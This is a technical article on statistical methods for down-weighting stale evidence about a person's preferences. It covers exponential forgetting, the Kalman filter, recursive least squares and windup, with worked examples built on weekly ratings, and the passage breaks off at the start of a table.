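# Exponential forgetting and power priors for down-weighting stale evidence about a person's preferences

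## What goes wrong when old evidence about a preference is kept or dropped

Exponential forgetting and power priors are two statistical methods for reducing the influence of old data on a current estimate. Exponential forgetting, which forecasters and control engineers have used since the 1950s, multiplies the weight of all past evidence by a fixed fraction at every step. The power prior, which statisticians proposed in 2000, uses an exponent between 0 and 1 to shrink the contribution of an earlier data set. A program can use either method to infer what a person wants from evidence with known dates, such as last year's film ratings or a choice between two draft emails in March.

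A program that keeps all old evidence at full weight may serve a preference that the person has outgrown. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 language models six months of conversation with a simulated user and then asked which of five replies would suit that user now. When a life event had changed the preference, one of the four wrong replies matched the old preference. If errors were spread evenly, 25% of them would fall on that reply. The average was 29.2%, which is only slightly higher, but all 25 models were above 25%. Dropping all the old evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the few recent ratings that remain can also mislead.

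### One noisy rating a week

Suppose an assistant has to learn how detailed a user wants its replies to be, on a scale from 0 (a single line) to 10 (everything there is to say). The level the user wants, θ, is the preference parameter, and the assistant never observes it directly. Once a week the user gives a rating, which equals θ plus a random error. We assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week, and that the ends of the scale don't matter. The ratings have variance σ², which is their average squared distance from θ, and standard deviation σ. We set σ = 1, so about two ratings in three fall within a point of θ.

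The likelihood is the probability of the observed rating, read as a function of θ. A rating of 7 is about 90 times as probable if θ is 7 as if θ is 4. The prior is the agent's belief about θ before the rating, for example a bell curve centred at 5 with a variance of 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the agent's belief after the rating, which becomes next week's prior.

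For bell curves, the update is easiest to calculate using precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior is centred at 5 with precision 0.25, and a single rating of 7 has precision 1, so the posterior has precision 1.25. Its centre is the precision-weighted average of 5 and 7, which is 6.6. Fifty ratings add 50 to the precision, even if θ has changed since they were given. The ordinary update does not lower the agent's stated confidence when the evidence goes out of date.

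The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two beliefs. It is the average, under the first belief, of the logarithm of the first belief's probability divided by the second's. It is zero only when the beliefs coincide, and swapping them generally changes its value. Two bell curves with the same variance v and centres d apart have a divergence of d²/(2v). If the centres are 4 and 7, the divergence is 4.5 when the variance is 1 and 225 when the variance is 0.02, so the same distance between centres gives a much larger divergence when both beliefs are confident.

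### Stale bias and estimation noise

Now suppose θ was 4 for 40 weeks and has been 7 for the last 10, perhaps because the user started a job in which details matter. The average of all 50 ratings will be around (40 × 4 + 10 × 7)/50 = 4.6, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 1/√50 = 0.14. An agent that relies on this average will be very sure of a number that is 2.4 points too low, or 17 standard errors from the truth. The average of the last 3 ratings will be around 7, the current value, but its standard error is 0.58, so it will miss by more than a point about one time in twelve.

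These are two different kinds of error, and they add up in a simple way. Take any weighted average of past ratings, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and write θᵢ for the value that the preference had when rating i came in. Then

expected squared error = (Σ wᵢθᵢ − θ)² + σ² Σ wᵢ²

The first term is the square of the stale bias, the error from evidence about an earlier θ. The second is the estimation noise, the error from random variation in a limited amount of evidence. There is no cross term because the random errors average out to zero. For all 50 ratings the sum is 5.76 + 0.02 = 5.78, and for the last 3 it is 0 + 0.33. Using the last 10 gives the lowest error, 0.10. Going back two weeks too far, to the last 12, raises it to 0.33, so including two stale ratings adds as much error here as dropping seven good ones.

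Dropping old evidence can do more harm than keeping it when a preference has changed only slightly, because the error from stale evidence grows with the square of the bias. If θ had moved by less than about 0.35 points ten weeks ago, the average of all 50 ratings would be more accurate than the average of the last 10, even though 80% of the ratings predate the change.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study this same problem of estimating a current mean from the last k periods. They bound the error by the sum of a bias term, which grows with k, and a statistical uncertainty term, which generally shrinks. The best k is large when the mean is stable and small when it fluctuates, but the agent doesn't know which is the case. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, extend this split between bias and uncertainty to weighted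 data and regression models. In their simulation of a smoothly moving target, total error was lowest with weights between the two extremes of nearly equal weighting and concentration on the latest observations.

The false confidence is in some ways worse than the error, because an agent could ask the user if its estimate were flagged as doubtful. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) reports this failure in a related problem, estimating from past records how well a decision rule would perform. Even a short window of old data could add enough bias to make the confidence interval invalid.

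### Choices between two replies

People rarely hand out weekly ratings. More often they pick one of two options, and the standard description of such picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and the person picks a over b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Suppose a reply's score drops by one for each point between its level of detail and θ, and the user sees one reply at level 5 and another at level 7. The user picks the level 7 reply 88% of the time if θ is 7, but only 12% of the time if θ is 4.

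A single choice of the fuller reply therefore favours θ = 7 over θ = 4 by a factor of about 7, whereas a rating of 7 favoured it by a factor of 90. An agent that had put 10% on the preference now being 7 and 90% on it still being 4 would, after that choice, still put 55% on 4. Because each choice like this is weak evidence, an agent that discards old ones loses evidence it needs.

The original model has fixed scores. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) let the score also depend on the date, so that r(a) becomes r(a, t). They point out that without the date, a real change of preference looks like label noise. Old and new choices contradict each other, and a fit that weights them equally lands somewhere in between, much as the average of 4.6 did.

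### Slow drift, a jump, and partial change

The value of old evidence depends on how θ moves. A common assumption is slow random drift, in which θ takes a small random step with variance q² each week. With q = 0.1, the typical movement over 50 weeks is about 0.7 points. Averaging the last k ratings gives a mean squared stale bias of roughly q²k/3 and estimation noise of σ²/k. Their sum is smallest near k = √3·σ/q, or 17 weeks. The table compares this case with the jump from 4 to 7.

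| Ratings averaged | Expected squared error, jump ten weeks ago | Expected squared error, slow drift with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 5.78 | 0.18 |
| Last 17 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| Last 12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Last 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Last 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Under slow drift, the agent that never forgets does better than the one that uses only the last three ratings, and any window from 10 to 17 weeks is nearly as good as the optimum. After the jump, the choice of window matters a great deal.

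Preferences can also keep drifting in one direction, which makes old evidence go stale faster because the changes no longer cancel out. For a mean that moves by at most Δ per period, Han and colleagues derive a best window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3). If drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error is halved. Simulations in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018) agree with the general pattern. At an intermediate drift rate, an intermediate window of 50 observations and an intermediate decay rate gave the lowest error.

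When a preference changes in a single jump, it is best to drop all evidence from before the jump and weight everything after it equally, which gradual fading with age cannot do. The difficulty is finding the date of the jump. Han and colleagues compare averages over windows of different lengths and shorten the window when those averages differ by more than noise would explain. Their procedure is nearly as accurate as if the date were known, up to a logarithmic factor. But detection can cause problems when change is frequent. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) describes a vicious circle under long and intensive drift, in which repeated detections lead to repeated resets and each reset makes the estimate noisy again.

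Some aspects of a preference can change while others stay the same. The user with the new job may want more detail but exactly the same friendly tone as before. If the agent now cuts its memory to ten weeks for both, it corrects its estimate of detail but makes the variance of its estimate of tone five times as large, for no benefit. The 2018 simulations on drift and forgetting rates include an extreme case, in which three distributions were held fixed while all the others drifted rapidly. Error there depended mainly on how well the learner estimated the fixed distributions, which calls for a long memory.

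Li and colleagues simulate users whose preferences stay constant until a life event changes some of them. To set the rates, they collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks. Before a planned event, each participant named six preferences it might affect, rated them on a seven-point scale, and rated them again two weeks later. In 17.5% of the 470 events analyzed, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points.

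The true rate of partial jumps is probably lower than 17.5%, because that figure counts raw movements and does not subtract rating noise. If nobody's preferences moved but each rating carried independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, about 8% of events would still meet the criterion (ignoring the ends of the scale). Estimating how much lower the true rate is would require a measure of the noise.

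### When the answer changes and the preference does not

There is direct evidence that this noise is large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between two chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Ignoring the option to call the replies about equal, people with fixed preferences who choose against them one time in five would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. The sample is small, but an agent that treated every reversal as a change of mind would often discard good evidence.

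*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 cases from a data set of chatbot ratings in which a person scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same "Hello" and its polite answer scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 57% of the cases to people having no real opinion, 32% to opinions constructed on the spot, and one case to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They chose the cases for their inconsistency and sorted them by judgment, so the percentages don't show how common such answers are in general. But the results suggest that a large difference between ratings is poor evidence of a changed preference, particularly when the user had no reason to care about the content.

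A person's choice can also change because their situation has changed, even though their preference hasn't. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but is at a market counter with only enough wristband credit for the self-serve urn. Urn coffee is the sensible order, but the user still prefers pour-over. The eight language models tested mostly missed this distinction when giving advice. In 71% to 92% of the scored pairs, they applied the stored preference in both of two contrasting situations. An agent that learns from behaviour can make the reverse mistake if it sees the user buy urn coffee and discards years of evidence that they prefer pour-over.

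The remedy in this case is to record the situation, and forgetting old evidence would do harm. Brock and Nagler show that in linear regression, the best predictor stays the same if only the amount of noise or only the mix of situations changes. Old data then add no bias from being out of date, and weighting the full history equally works as well as it would if nothing had changed. Many existing measures of drift track how much the data as a whole have changed, so an agent that used one to decide how much to forget would discard good evidence whenever the noise grew. The result assumes that the model has the right form and that its inputs include the relevant circumstances. If the agent has no record of the credit on the wristband, it can't distinguish a short-lived shortage of money from a sudden change in taste.

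An agent that down-weights old evidence has to decide how fast the weight should fall with age and what to believe once the weight is gone. The second question rarely matters while ratings arrive every week, because new evidence replaces the old. But if the user stops giving ratings for three months, the old ratings fade and nothing replaces them. The agent then needs a fallback belief, which could be its last estimate with a wider margin of error or whatever it assumed before the first rating.

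## Exponential forgetting in forecasting and recursive least squares, from the 1950s

*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces exponential weighting to Robert Brown, an analyst for the US Navy during the Second World War. In 1944 Brown built a model for tracking submarines that ran on a mechanical computing device. The device estimated a submarine's velocity and how far ahead of the submarine a destroyer should aim its depth charges.

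In the early 1950s Brown adapted the method to figures that arrive at intervals, such as the demand for spare parts. A moving average of the last twelve figures requires storing twelve numbers for every part, while Brown's method needs only the current estimate. According to Gardner, this reduction in storage led the Navy to adopt it throughout its inventory systems. Brown presented the work at a conference in 1956 and published a book on it in 1959. Charles Holt, working independently with Navy support, developed a similar method for series with a trend and a different one for seasonal patterns. His 1957 memorandum was not published until 2004, but the methods became well known in 1960, when Peter Winters tested them on real data.

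Forecasters call the method exponential smoothing. Control engineers use the same weights in more general models, where they speak of exponential forgetting.

### Updating the estimate after each rating

In the weekly example, a rating that is j weeks old gets the weight λ^j, where the forgetting factor λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.9, this week's rating has weight 1, last week's has 0.9, and one from ten weeks ago has 0.35. The estimate m is the number that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors

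J(m) = Σ λ^j (yₜ₋ⱼ − m)²

where yₜ₋ⱼ is the rating from j weeks ago. The derivative of J is zero when m is the weighted average of the ratings, Σ λ^j yₜ₋ⱼ / Σ λ^j.

The agent doesn't need to keep the ratings to calculate this. When a new one arrives, every old weight shrinks by the factor λ and the new rating enters with weight 1. If S is the total weight, then

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + 1

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − mₜ₋₁)/Sₜ

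At λ = 1, S simply counts the ratings and m is their ordinary average. At any lower value, S levels off at 1/(1−λ), where the weight lost each week equals the weight gained. This limit is the effective memory, which is 10 observations at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. Once S has reached it, the update becomes Brown's rule:

mₜ = λmₜ₋₁ + (1−λ)yₜ

Suppose the estimate is 4 and the user gives a rating of 7. At λ = 0.9 the estimate moves to 4.3. If the estimate were a plain average of 50 ratings, with no forgetting, it would move only to 4.06, and the weight on each new rating would keep shrinking.

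With an effective memory of 10, about 35% of the weight still lies on ratings older than the last ten. Blok (1997), in *Discounted Least Squares Curve Fitting*, came to the method after fitting lines to the last N points of a series and finding that his forecast jumped whenever an outlier fell out of the window. Under gradual discounting, the outlier's influence fades smoothly. Blok had read almost nothing on the subject and assumed, correctly, that someone had found the method before him.

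### The best forgetting factor for a slow drift

How large λ should be depends on how fast θ moves. Suppose θ follows the random walk from the earlier table, with a step of variance q² each week. After a new rating, the error in m has three parts. The old error survives, multiplied by λ. This week's drift also enters multiplied by λ, because the estimate makes up only a fraction 1−λ of it. The noise in the new rating enters multiplied by 1−λ. The three parts are independent, so their variances add. If v is the expected squared error once it has settled down,

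v = λ²(v + q²) + (1−λ)²σ²

and therefore

v = [λ²q² + (1−λ)²σ²] / (1−λ²)

The q² term is the average squared bias from stale evidence, and the σ² term is the estimation noise. With q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the two terms have the following values.

| λ | Effective memory (weeks) | Squared stale bias | Estimation noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.13 |
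| 0.905 | 10.5 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

These are long-run figures. At λ = 0.99, ratings more than four years old carry about 12% of the weight, so an agent would need several years of weekly ratings before its error approached 0.50.

Setting the derivative of v to zero gives a short condition for the best λ:

λq² = (1−λ)²σ²

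For q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the solution is λ ≈ 0.905, with an error of 0.095. This is about 14% lower than the error of 0.11 from the best simple window in the earlier table, the last 17 ratings. The effective memory is only 10.5 ratings, shorter than that window, but an exponentially weighted average has the same noise as a plain average of (1+λ)/(1−λ) ratings, which is 20 here, because the many small weights on older ratings still help to cancel random errors.

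When drift is slow, the best value of 1−λ is close to q/σ, and the error is approximately

v ≈ ½[(1−λ)σ² + q²/(1−λ)]

Under this approximation, setting 1−λ to half or double its best value raises the expected squared error by about 25%, and setting it ten times too high or too low raises the error to about five times the minimum. An agent can therefore do well with only a rough idea of how fast a person's preferences drift. Even at the best λ, the expected squared error stays at about qσ, however many years of ratings the agent has.

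### Muth's result and the Kalman filter

The condition above gives the best λ, but it doesn't show whether some other pattern of weights would beat an exponential one. John Muth answered this in 1960. Milton Friedman had assumed that consumers forecast their income with exponentially declining weights on past income, and had defended the assumption only as plausible. Muth worked backwards from these forecasts and found that they are the best possible linear ones when the observed series is a random walk plus independent noise. Since a random walk has no tendency to go up or down, the best forecast for next week is also the best for any later week.

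QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* derives this result with the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published the same year. In the lecture's example, the drift has a standard deviation of 1 per period and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Each optimal weight is 0.819 times the weight on the next more recent observation, and the condition for the best λ gives the same number.

The Kalman filter alternates between two steps. Before a new rating, it allows for drift by adding q² to the variance of its estimate, which we can call P. After the rating, it adds 1/σ² to the precision, as in the ordinary Bayesian update. Exponential forgetting has the same second step, but its first step multiplies the precision by λ. Dividing the variance by λ has the same effect, and

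P/λ = P + (1/λ − 1)P

So exponential forgetting is a Kalman filter that sets the added variance to (1/λ − 1) times its current variance, P. In the long run P settles at (1−λ)σ², so the added variance settles at (1−λ)²σ²/λ. Setting this equal to q² gives the same condition for the best λ as before, and with that λ the two methods eventually use identical weights.

Choosing λ therefore implicitly assumes how fast the person changes. If σ = 1, λ = 0.905 implies that θ typically moves by 0.1 points a week, 0.99 implies 0.01 points, and 0.5 implies 0.7. The forgetting factor in the bottom row of the table would have been right for a user whose preferences drifted a tenth as fast.

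Exponential forgetting and the Kalman filter differ before they reach a steady state. With a prior variance of 4 and λ = 0.905, forgetting adds 0.42 to the variance in the first week, while the Kalman filter adds 0.01. This difference has little effect on accuracy. If both start with no prior information, the expected squared error after ten ratings is 0.127 for the Kalman filter and 0.129 for forgetting.

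The Kalman filter and exponential forgetting differ more clearly during a gap in the ratings. The Kalman filter's variance grows by the same amount every week, while under forgetting the variance grows by the same percentage. Over a long gap, this percentage growth causes windup, in which precision collapses towards zero.

### Why the stated confidence is usually wrong

In a Naval Postgraduate School report, Zehna (1966) criticized the method's measure of uncertainty, an estimate of variability based on the mean absolute deviation. The recursive version calculates a variance as part of the update, but this variance has a different problem.

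With forgetting, each new rating multiplies the old precision by λ and adds 1/σ². The precision levels off at 1/((1−λ)σ²), so the agent reports a variance of (1−λ)σ². This variance equals the true error v only at the best λ, where λq² = (1−λ)²σ².

With q = 0.1, an agent that uses λ = 0.99 claims a variance of 0.01 when its expected squared error is about 0.50. Its supposed 95% interval extends about 0.2 points either side of the estimate and contains θ only about 22% of the time. An agent that uses λ = 0.5 is too cautious, claiming a variance of 0.50 when its expected squared error is 0.34. If θ stays fixed, an agent that uses λ = 0.905 is also too cautious, claiming 0.095 when its expected squared error is 0.05, because it allows for drift that isn't happening.

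The choice of λ also affects the agent's stated confidence more than its accuracy. At λ = 0.95, the expected squared error is only 24% above the minimum, but the agent reports a variance of 0.05 when the true variance is 0.12.

Precision depends only on how many ratings there were and when they arrived, not on their values. If the user's ratings suddenly moved from around 4 to around 7, the agent would revise its estimate but would be just as confident as if they had stayed around 4.

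Blok suggests a partial remedy when σ² is unknown. The agent estimates it by dividing the weighted sum of squared residuals by the effective number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. He warns that the procedure assumes a good fit. With the drifting ratings at λ = 0.99, it would count drift as extra rating noise and estimate σ² at about 1.5, when its true value is 1. The claimed variance would rise from 0.010 to 0.015, still far below 0.50.

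A better check compares the agent's forecasts with the ratings that follow. At λ = 0.99, the agent expects its squared error in predicting the next rating to average 1.01, but the actual average is 1.51. Noise in the new rating makes up most of both figures, so the difference takes dozens of weeks to become clear. An agent with a long record can run the same comparison for several values of λ and keep the one that gives the most accurate forecasts.

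### After a jump, and during a steady trend

Exponential forgetting is best suited to a random walk. When θ instead makes a single jump of size Δ, each rating moves the estimate a fraction 1−λ of the remaining distance to the new value, so the bias after k ratings is Δλ^k. Blok illustrates this with a long series of ones that switches to zeros, after which the fitted value falls to λ, then λ², and so on. The time it takes to fall to 37% of its starting value differs from the effective memory by less than one observation.

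For the user who moved from 4 to 7, an agent with λ = 0.905 still has an estimate 2.7 points too low after the first new rating, an error of nearly nine times the standard deviation it reports. The estimate is 1.1 points too low after ten ratings and 0.3 points too low after about 23. With λ = 0.99, reducing the error to 0.3 points takes 229 ratings, or more than four years.

Ten weeks after the jump, the expected squared error at λ = 0.905 is about 1.3, compared with 0.10 for an average of only the ratings since the jump. A smaller λ removes the old ratings faster, but it also discounts the good recent ones more. The best value for that week is about 0.75, which gives an error of 0.17.

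One response is to lower λ when forecasts start to go wrong and raise it again afterwards. Control engineers had tried a variable λ by 1979, the date of a report by Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie cited in *Self-tuning controllers based on pole-zero placement*. Gains were slower to appear in forecasting, where Gardner's 2005 review describes a then-new adaptive method for simple smoothing as the first to show a credible improvement in accuracy over a fixed parameter. However, a single surprising rating is usually noise, and an agent that responds by forgetting faster gives that rating more weight.

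If θ rises steadily by Δ every week, the estimate lags it by a constant Δλ/(1−λ). At λ = 0.905, a rise of 0.05 points a week leaves the estimate about half a point behind. The squared lag grows with the square of the effective memory, whereas under a random walk the squared stale bias grows only in proportion to the effective memory. Under a steady trend, the best effective memory is therefore of order Δ^(−2/3), the same power that Han and colleagues found for the best window.

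Holt's method removes the lag by estimating the slope as well. It smooths the changes in the level to get a slope, then adds the slope to the old level before comparing the sum with the new observation. Estimating both the level and the slope from the same noisy ratings increases the estimation noise. Extending the slope indefinitely would also push the predicted preference past the end of a 0–10 scale. Later versions damp the trend so that the forecast levels off, and Gardner considered a damped trend hard to beat as a default forecasting method.

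### Recursive least squares

A preference usually has more than one part. Suppose the user wants a certain level of detail in replies about leisure and some extra detail in replies about work. The preference parameter is now a vector θ with two entries, the base level and the extra for work. Each rating comes with a vector φ, which is (1, 1) for a work reply and (1, 0) for a leisure reply. The expected rating is φᵀθ, the sum of the entries that apply.

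Recursive least squares fits such a model one observation at a time. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, give the cost function for the version with exponential forgetting. In the notation of the weekly example, it is

J(θ) = Σ λ^j (yₜ₋ⱼ − φₜ₋ⱼᵀθ)² + λ^t (θ − θ₀)ᵀR₀(θ − θ₀)

The second term represents the belief before any ratings, centred at θ₀ with precision matrix R₀. It fades at the same rate as the evidence. The value of θ that minimizes J follows from two updates:

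Rₜ = λRₜ₋₁ + φₜφₜᵀ

θ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₋₁ + Rₜ⁻¹φₜ(yₜ − φₜᵀθ̂ₜ₋₁)

R corresponds to S in the one-number case. It is the precision matrix in units where σ² = 1, and it measures how much evidence there is about each part of θ.

Suppose half the ratings concern work, λ = 0.9, and R has settled near its average, with rows (10, 5) and (5, 5). The agent expects a rating of 5 for a work reply and the user gives 8. After the update, R has rows (10, 5.5) and (5.5, 5.5), and R⁻¹φ is (0, 0.18). The extra for work rises by 0.55, and the base level doesn't change because the leisure ratings already account for it.

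The same step reduced the weight of the leisure evidence from 5 to 4.5, although the user said nothing about leisure. If the next fifty ratings all concern work, the agent will forget almost everything it knew about leisure.

Control engineers used recursive least squares to control processes whose behaviour they didn't know in advance. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a controller that estimates a model of the process by least squares and calculates its control actions from it. They assumed the unknown parameters were constant. Åström, Borisson and colleagues (1975), in *Theory and applications of adaptive regulators based on recursive parameter estimation*, noted that such regulators could also handle slowly varying parameters. Without forgetting, R grows with every observation and the corrections shrink, so the controller eventually stops responding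 to change.

### How far the trade-off generalizes

The formula for v assumes a single parameter and one rating every week. Lei Guo, Lennart Ljung and Pierre Priouret (1993), in *Performance Analysis of the Forgetting Factor RLS Algorithm*, obtained a similar result for vectors. They showed that the tracking error, measured by its covariance matrix, is of order

(1−λ) + γ²/(1−λ)

where γ reflects the speed at which the parameters change. The first term is estimation noise and the second is stale bias, in the same proportions to 1−λ as in the approximation for the weekly ratings. It follows that the best 1−λ is proportional to γ.

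The result requires inputs that vary enough to reveal every part of θ, which means their covariance matrix must stay away from singularity at all times. Guo, Ljung and Priouret proved that R⁻¹ remains bounded if and only if this condition holds. A user who asked only about work would violate it, because the ratings could never separate the base level from the extra. The second term also has this form only when changes don't persist in one direction. Under a steady trend, the squared lag grows as 1/(1−λ)², as it did for the single rating.

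Campi (1994), in *Performance of RLS Identification Algorithms with Forgetting Factor*, allows more kinds of drift but proves less about the size of the error. The parameters may follow trends or seasonal patterns as long as their mean squared change per step is bounded, and λ may vary over time. The inputs must vary enough on average, and their dependence on the distant past must die out. Under these conditions, the mean squared tracking error stays bounded whenever the average size of the covariance matrix does.

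Campi also identifies a critical value of λ above which the covariance matrix is guaranteed to stay bounded. The less informative the inputs, the closer this value is to 1. If a user asks about leisure only once every few months, the estimator therefore needs a longer memory, even if their taste in leisure replies drifts as fast as everything else. With a shorter memory, R⁻¹ becomes large in the leisure direction, and the next leisure rating moves the estimate too far. Engineers call the resulting swings bursting. László Gerencsér had earlier shown that the error is small with high probability when drift is slow and λ is matched to the drift rate. His result still allowed rare, very large errors, which Campi limits by bounding the mean squared error.

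Lai and Bernstein express ten variants of recursive least squares as a single update, in which the new precision equals the old precision R minus a forgetting matrix F plus the new evidence. Exponential forgetting is the case F = (1−λ)R. Their main robustness theorem assumes limits on the drift per step, the noise, the errors in the inputs and the parameters θ themselves, but it requires no model of how the parameters drift. The inputs must also be bounded and keep providing information about every part of θ, and the precision must stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, the estimation error eventually falls below a bound that increases with the largest drift and the largest noise.

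This bound can be very loose. In the weekly example, suppose λ is 0.905, θ never moves by more than 0.1 points in a week, and no rating is off by more than 1 point. Lai and Bernstein's formula then gives a bound of about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A direct calculation for this simple case shows that the error can't exceed about 2 points in the long run. The theorem is useful for proving that an estimator won't diverge, but the earlier formula for v is a much better guide to choosing λ.

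### Learning the weights from the record

All of these results take λ, or at least its range, as given. To set λ well, the agent needs to know q and σ, and it usually knows neither. Qian and Zheng (2025), in *Model-free Online Learning for the Kalman Filter*, study a more general version of this problem. A forecaster predicts the next observation from a linear system with Gaussian noise, without knowing how the system moves or how large the noise is. Its regret is its total squared prediction error minus that of a Kalman filter built with full knowledge of the system.

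Qian and Zheng prove that, with high probability, the regret of their algorithm after N observations is at most of order (log N)³. The average excess error per observation therefore shrinks towards zero. The best earlier bound for this kind of system was of order (log N)⁶.

The forgetting factor in this algorithm weights the inputs within each example, whereas λ weights whole examples. Each example consists of p consecutive observations and the one that follows, which the algorithm predicts by learning a coefficient for each lag. In the true Kalman filter these coefficients shrink exponentially with the lag, and ordinary least squares tends to overestimate the small ones. Qian and Zheng multiply each lagged input by a power of their factor, which is equivalent to penalizing the coefficients on older lags more heavily. Every past example still counts in full. The theorem also holds when the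 factor equals 1, which means no forgetting, so the better order comes from the proof rather than from forgetting. Qian and Zheng acknowledge this and credit forgetting with reducing the constants.

They also tested ordinary discounting of old examples on a simulated target-tracking problem with 7,680 observations. Compared with no discounting, a factor of 0.9999 improved the predictions slightly, and 0.99 made them considerably worse. The rules governing the target's motion stayed the same throughout, so old examples of how it moved were as informative as new ones.

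The same distinction applies to a user whose preferences drift at a steady pace. A rating from three years ago is almost no evidence of how much detail the user wants today. But together with the ratings around it, it is still good evidence of how fast the user's preferences drift and how noisy the ratings are, and so of which λ to use. An agent that stores only m and S, as Brown's method allows, loses that evidence.

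## What happens when no evidence arrives, and the repairs since the 1980s

Exponential forgetting causes windup when a user stops giving ratings for months, or keeps rating one aspect of the replies and never comments on another. Forgetting continues, so precision falls towards zero wherever no new evidence arrives.

### How windup develops

Suppose θ has two parts, the level of detail the user wants and the level of formality. The user answered fifty questions about formality during setup, so the agent begins with a precision of 50 about formality. Since then the user has rated only detail, once a week. At λ = 0.9, precision about detail settles at 10. Precision about formality falls by 10% a week, to about 6 after 20 weeks and below 0.5 after 44.

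The estimate of formality doesn't move during this time, because ratings of detail carry no information about it. But the next formality rating can move it too far. Suppose the user still wants a formality of 3 but happens to give a rating of 6. At the original precision of 50, that rating would move the estimate from 3 to 3.06. After 44 weeks without a formality rating, it would move the estimate to 5.0.

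A rating that depends only slightly on formality can do more harm. After 81 weeks the precision is about 0.01. Suppose the user now rates a reply in which formality matters a tenth as much as detail, so that φ = (1, 0.1), and the rating is one point too high by chance. The update attributes about half of that point to formality, because the agent is least sure of its formality estimate. Since the coefficient on formality is only 0.1, the estimate has to rise by nearly five points to account for that half point. With the original precision it would have risen by less than 0.002.

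In their 2023 paper *Exponential Resetting and Cyclic Resetting Recursive Least Squares*, Lai and Bernstein simulated the same failure with four parameters and λ = 0.9. For 500 steps in the middle of the run, they cut the typical input to a tenth of its earlier size and left the noise unchanged. The largest variance in the covariance matrix rose above 100, and the estimates became erratic.

An agent that checks only its forecasts may not notice the problem. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, prove that when θ is fixed and there is no noise, the prediction error converges to zero even if the inputs don't reveal every part of θ. So an agent can predict every rating of detail correctly while losing what it knew about formality. The initial prior doesn't prevent this loss, because it fades along with the evidence. According to *Forgetting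 Strategies*, in the documentation for the Bayesian estimation library bayesianbandits, the precision matrix eventually gets so close to singular that the library's calculations fail.

### Persistent excitation

Windup can't occur if the inputs are persistently exciting, which is the formal version of the earlier requirement that they vary enough. A sequence of inputs φ is persistently exciting if there are fixed numbers N and α > 0 such that, for every starting point k and every direction u (a vector of length 1),

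Σ (φᵢᵀu)² ≥ α, summing over i = k, …, k+N

Any N+1 consecutive ratings must therefore contain a minimum amount of evidence about every combination of the parameters. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, each input consists of the current and previous values of a signal. The signal varies for 2,500 steps and then stays at 1. From then on, each observation gives evidence only about the sum of the two parameters, and at λ = 0.9 the precision about their difference falls to zero.

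When the condition holds, Goel and colleagues show that precision never falls below

λ^N (1−λ)α / (1−λ^(N+1))

Suppose λ = 0.9 and the user rates formality every tenth week and detail in the other nine. Then N = 9 and α = 1, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.06 on the precision. The bound is loose here, because once the initial precision has faded, precision about formality falls from 1.5 just after each formality rating to 0.6 nine weeks later.

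The definition requires that no gap ever exceed the limit. An engineer can often meet this requirement by adding a small test signal to the input. An assistant could similarly ask about formality every few weeks, but the user may get annoyed and stop answering.

### Forgetting by the calendar or by the rating

In a controller that takes measurements at fixed intervals, the number of steps since an observation also measures elapsed time. A person's ratings can arrive irregularly, so the two can differ. Discounting by calendar time gives a rating the weight λ^(weeks since the rating), while discounting per observation gives it λ^(number of later ratings). These weights agree in the weekly example because there is exactly one rating a week.

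Under per-observation discounting, evidence about a person's preferences loses no weight until they give a new rating. If a user returns after three years, the agent's estimate has the same uncertainty as on the day they left. That would be right only if preferences never changed between ratings.

Per-observation discounting also forgets too much when ratings arrive quickly. If the user gives ten ratings in one afternoon at λ = 0.9, the first counts only 39% as much as the last, and together they count as 6.5 ratings. This discards a third of the evidence even though the user's wishes have hardly changed in an afternoon. And if the user rates detail 20 times a week, an agent that discounts its evidence about every preference at each rating cuts its precision about formality by 88% every week.

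Calendar discounting avoids both problems, but it causes windup during a silence. To show how much it over-forgets, the table compares the agent's precision under discounting and under the random walk, where variance grows by q² a week, as the silence continues. Both start from the steady state of the weekly example, with σ = 1, q = 0.1 and the matching λ of 0.905.

| Weeks since the last rating | Forgetting per observation | Random walk | Forgetting by the calendar |
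|---|---|---|---|
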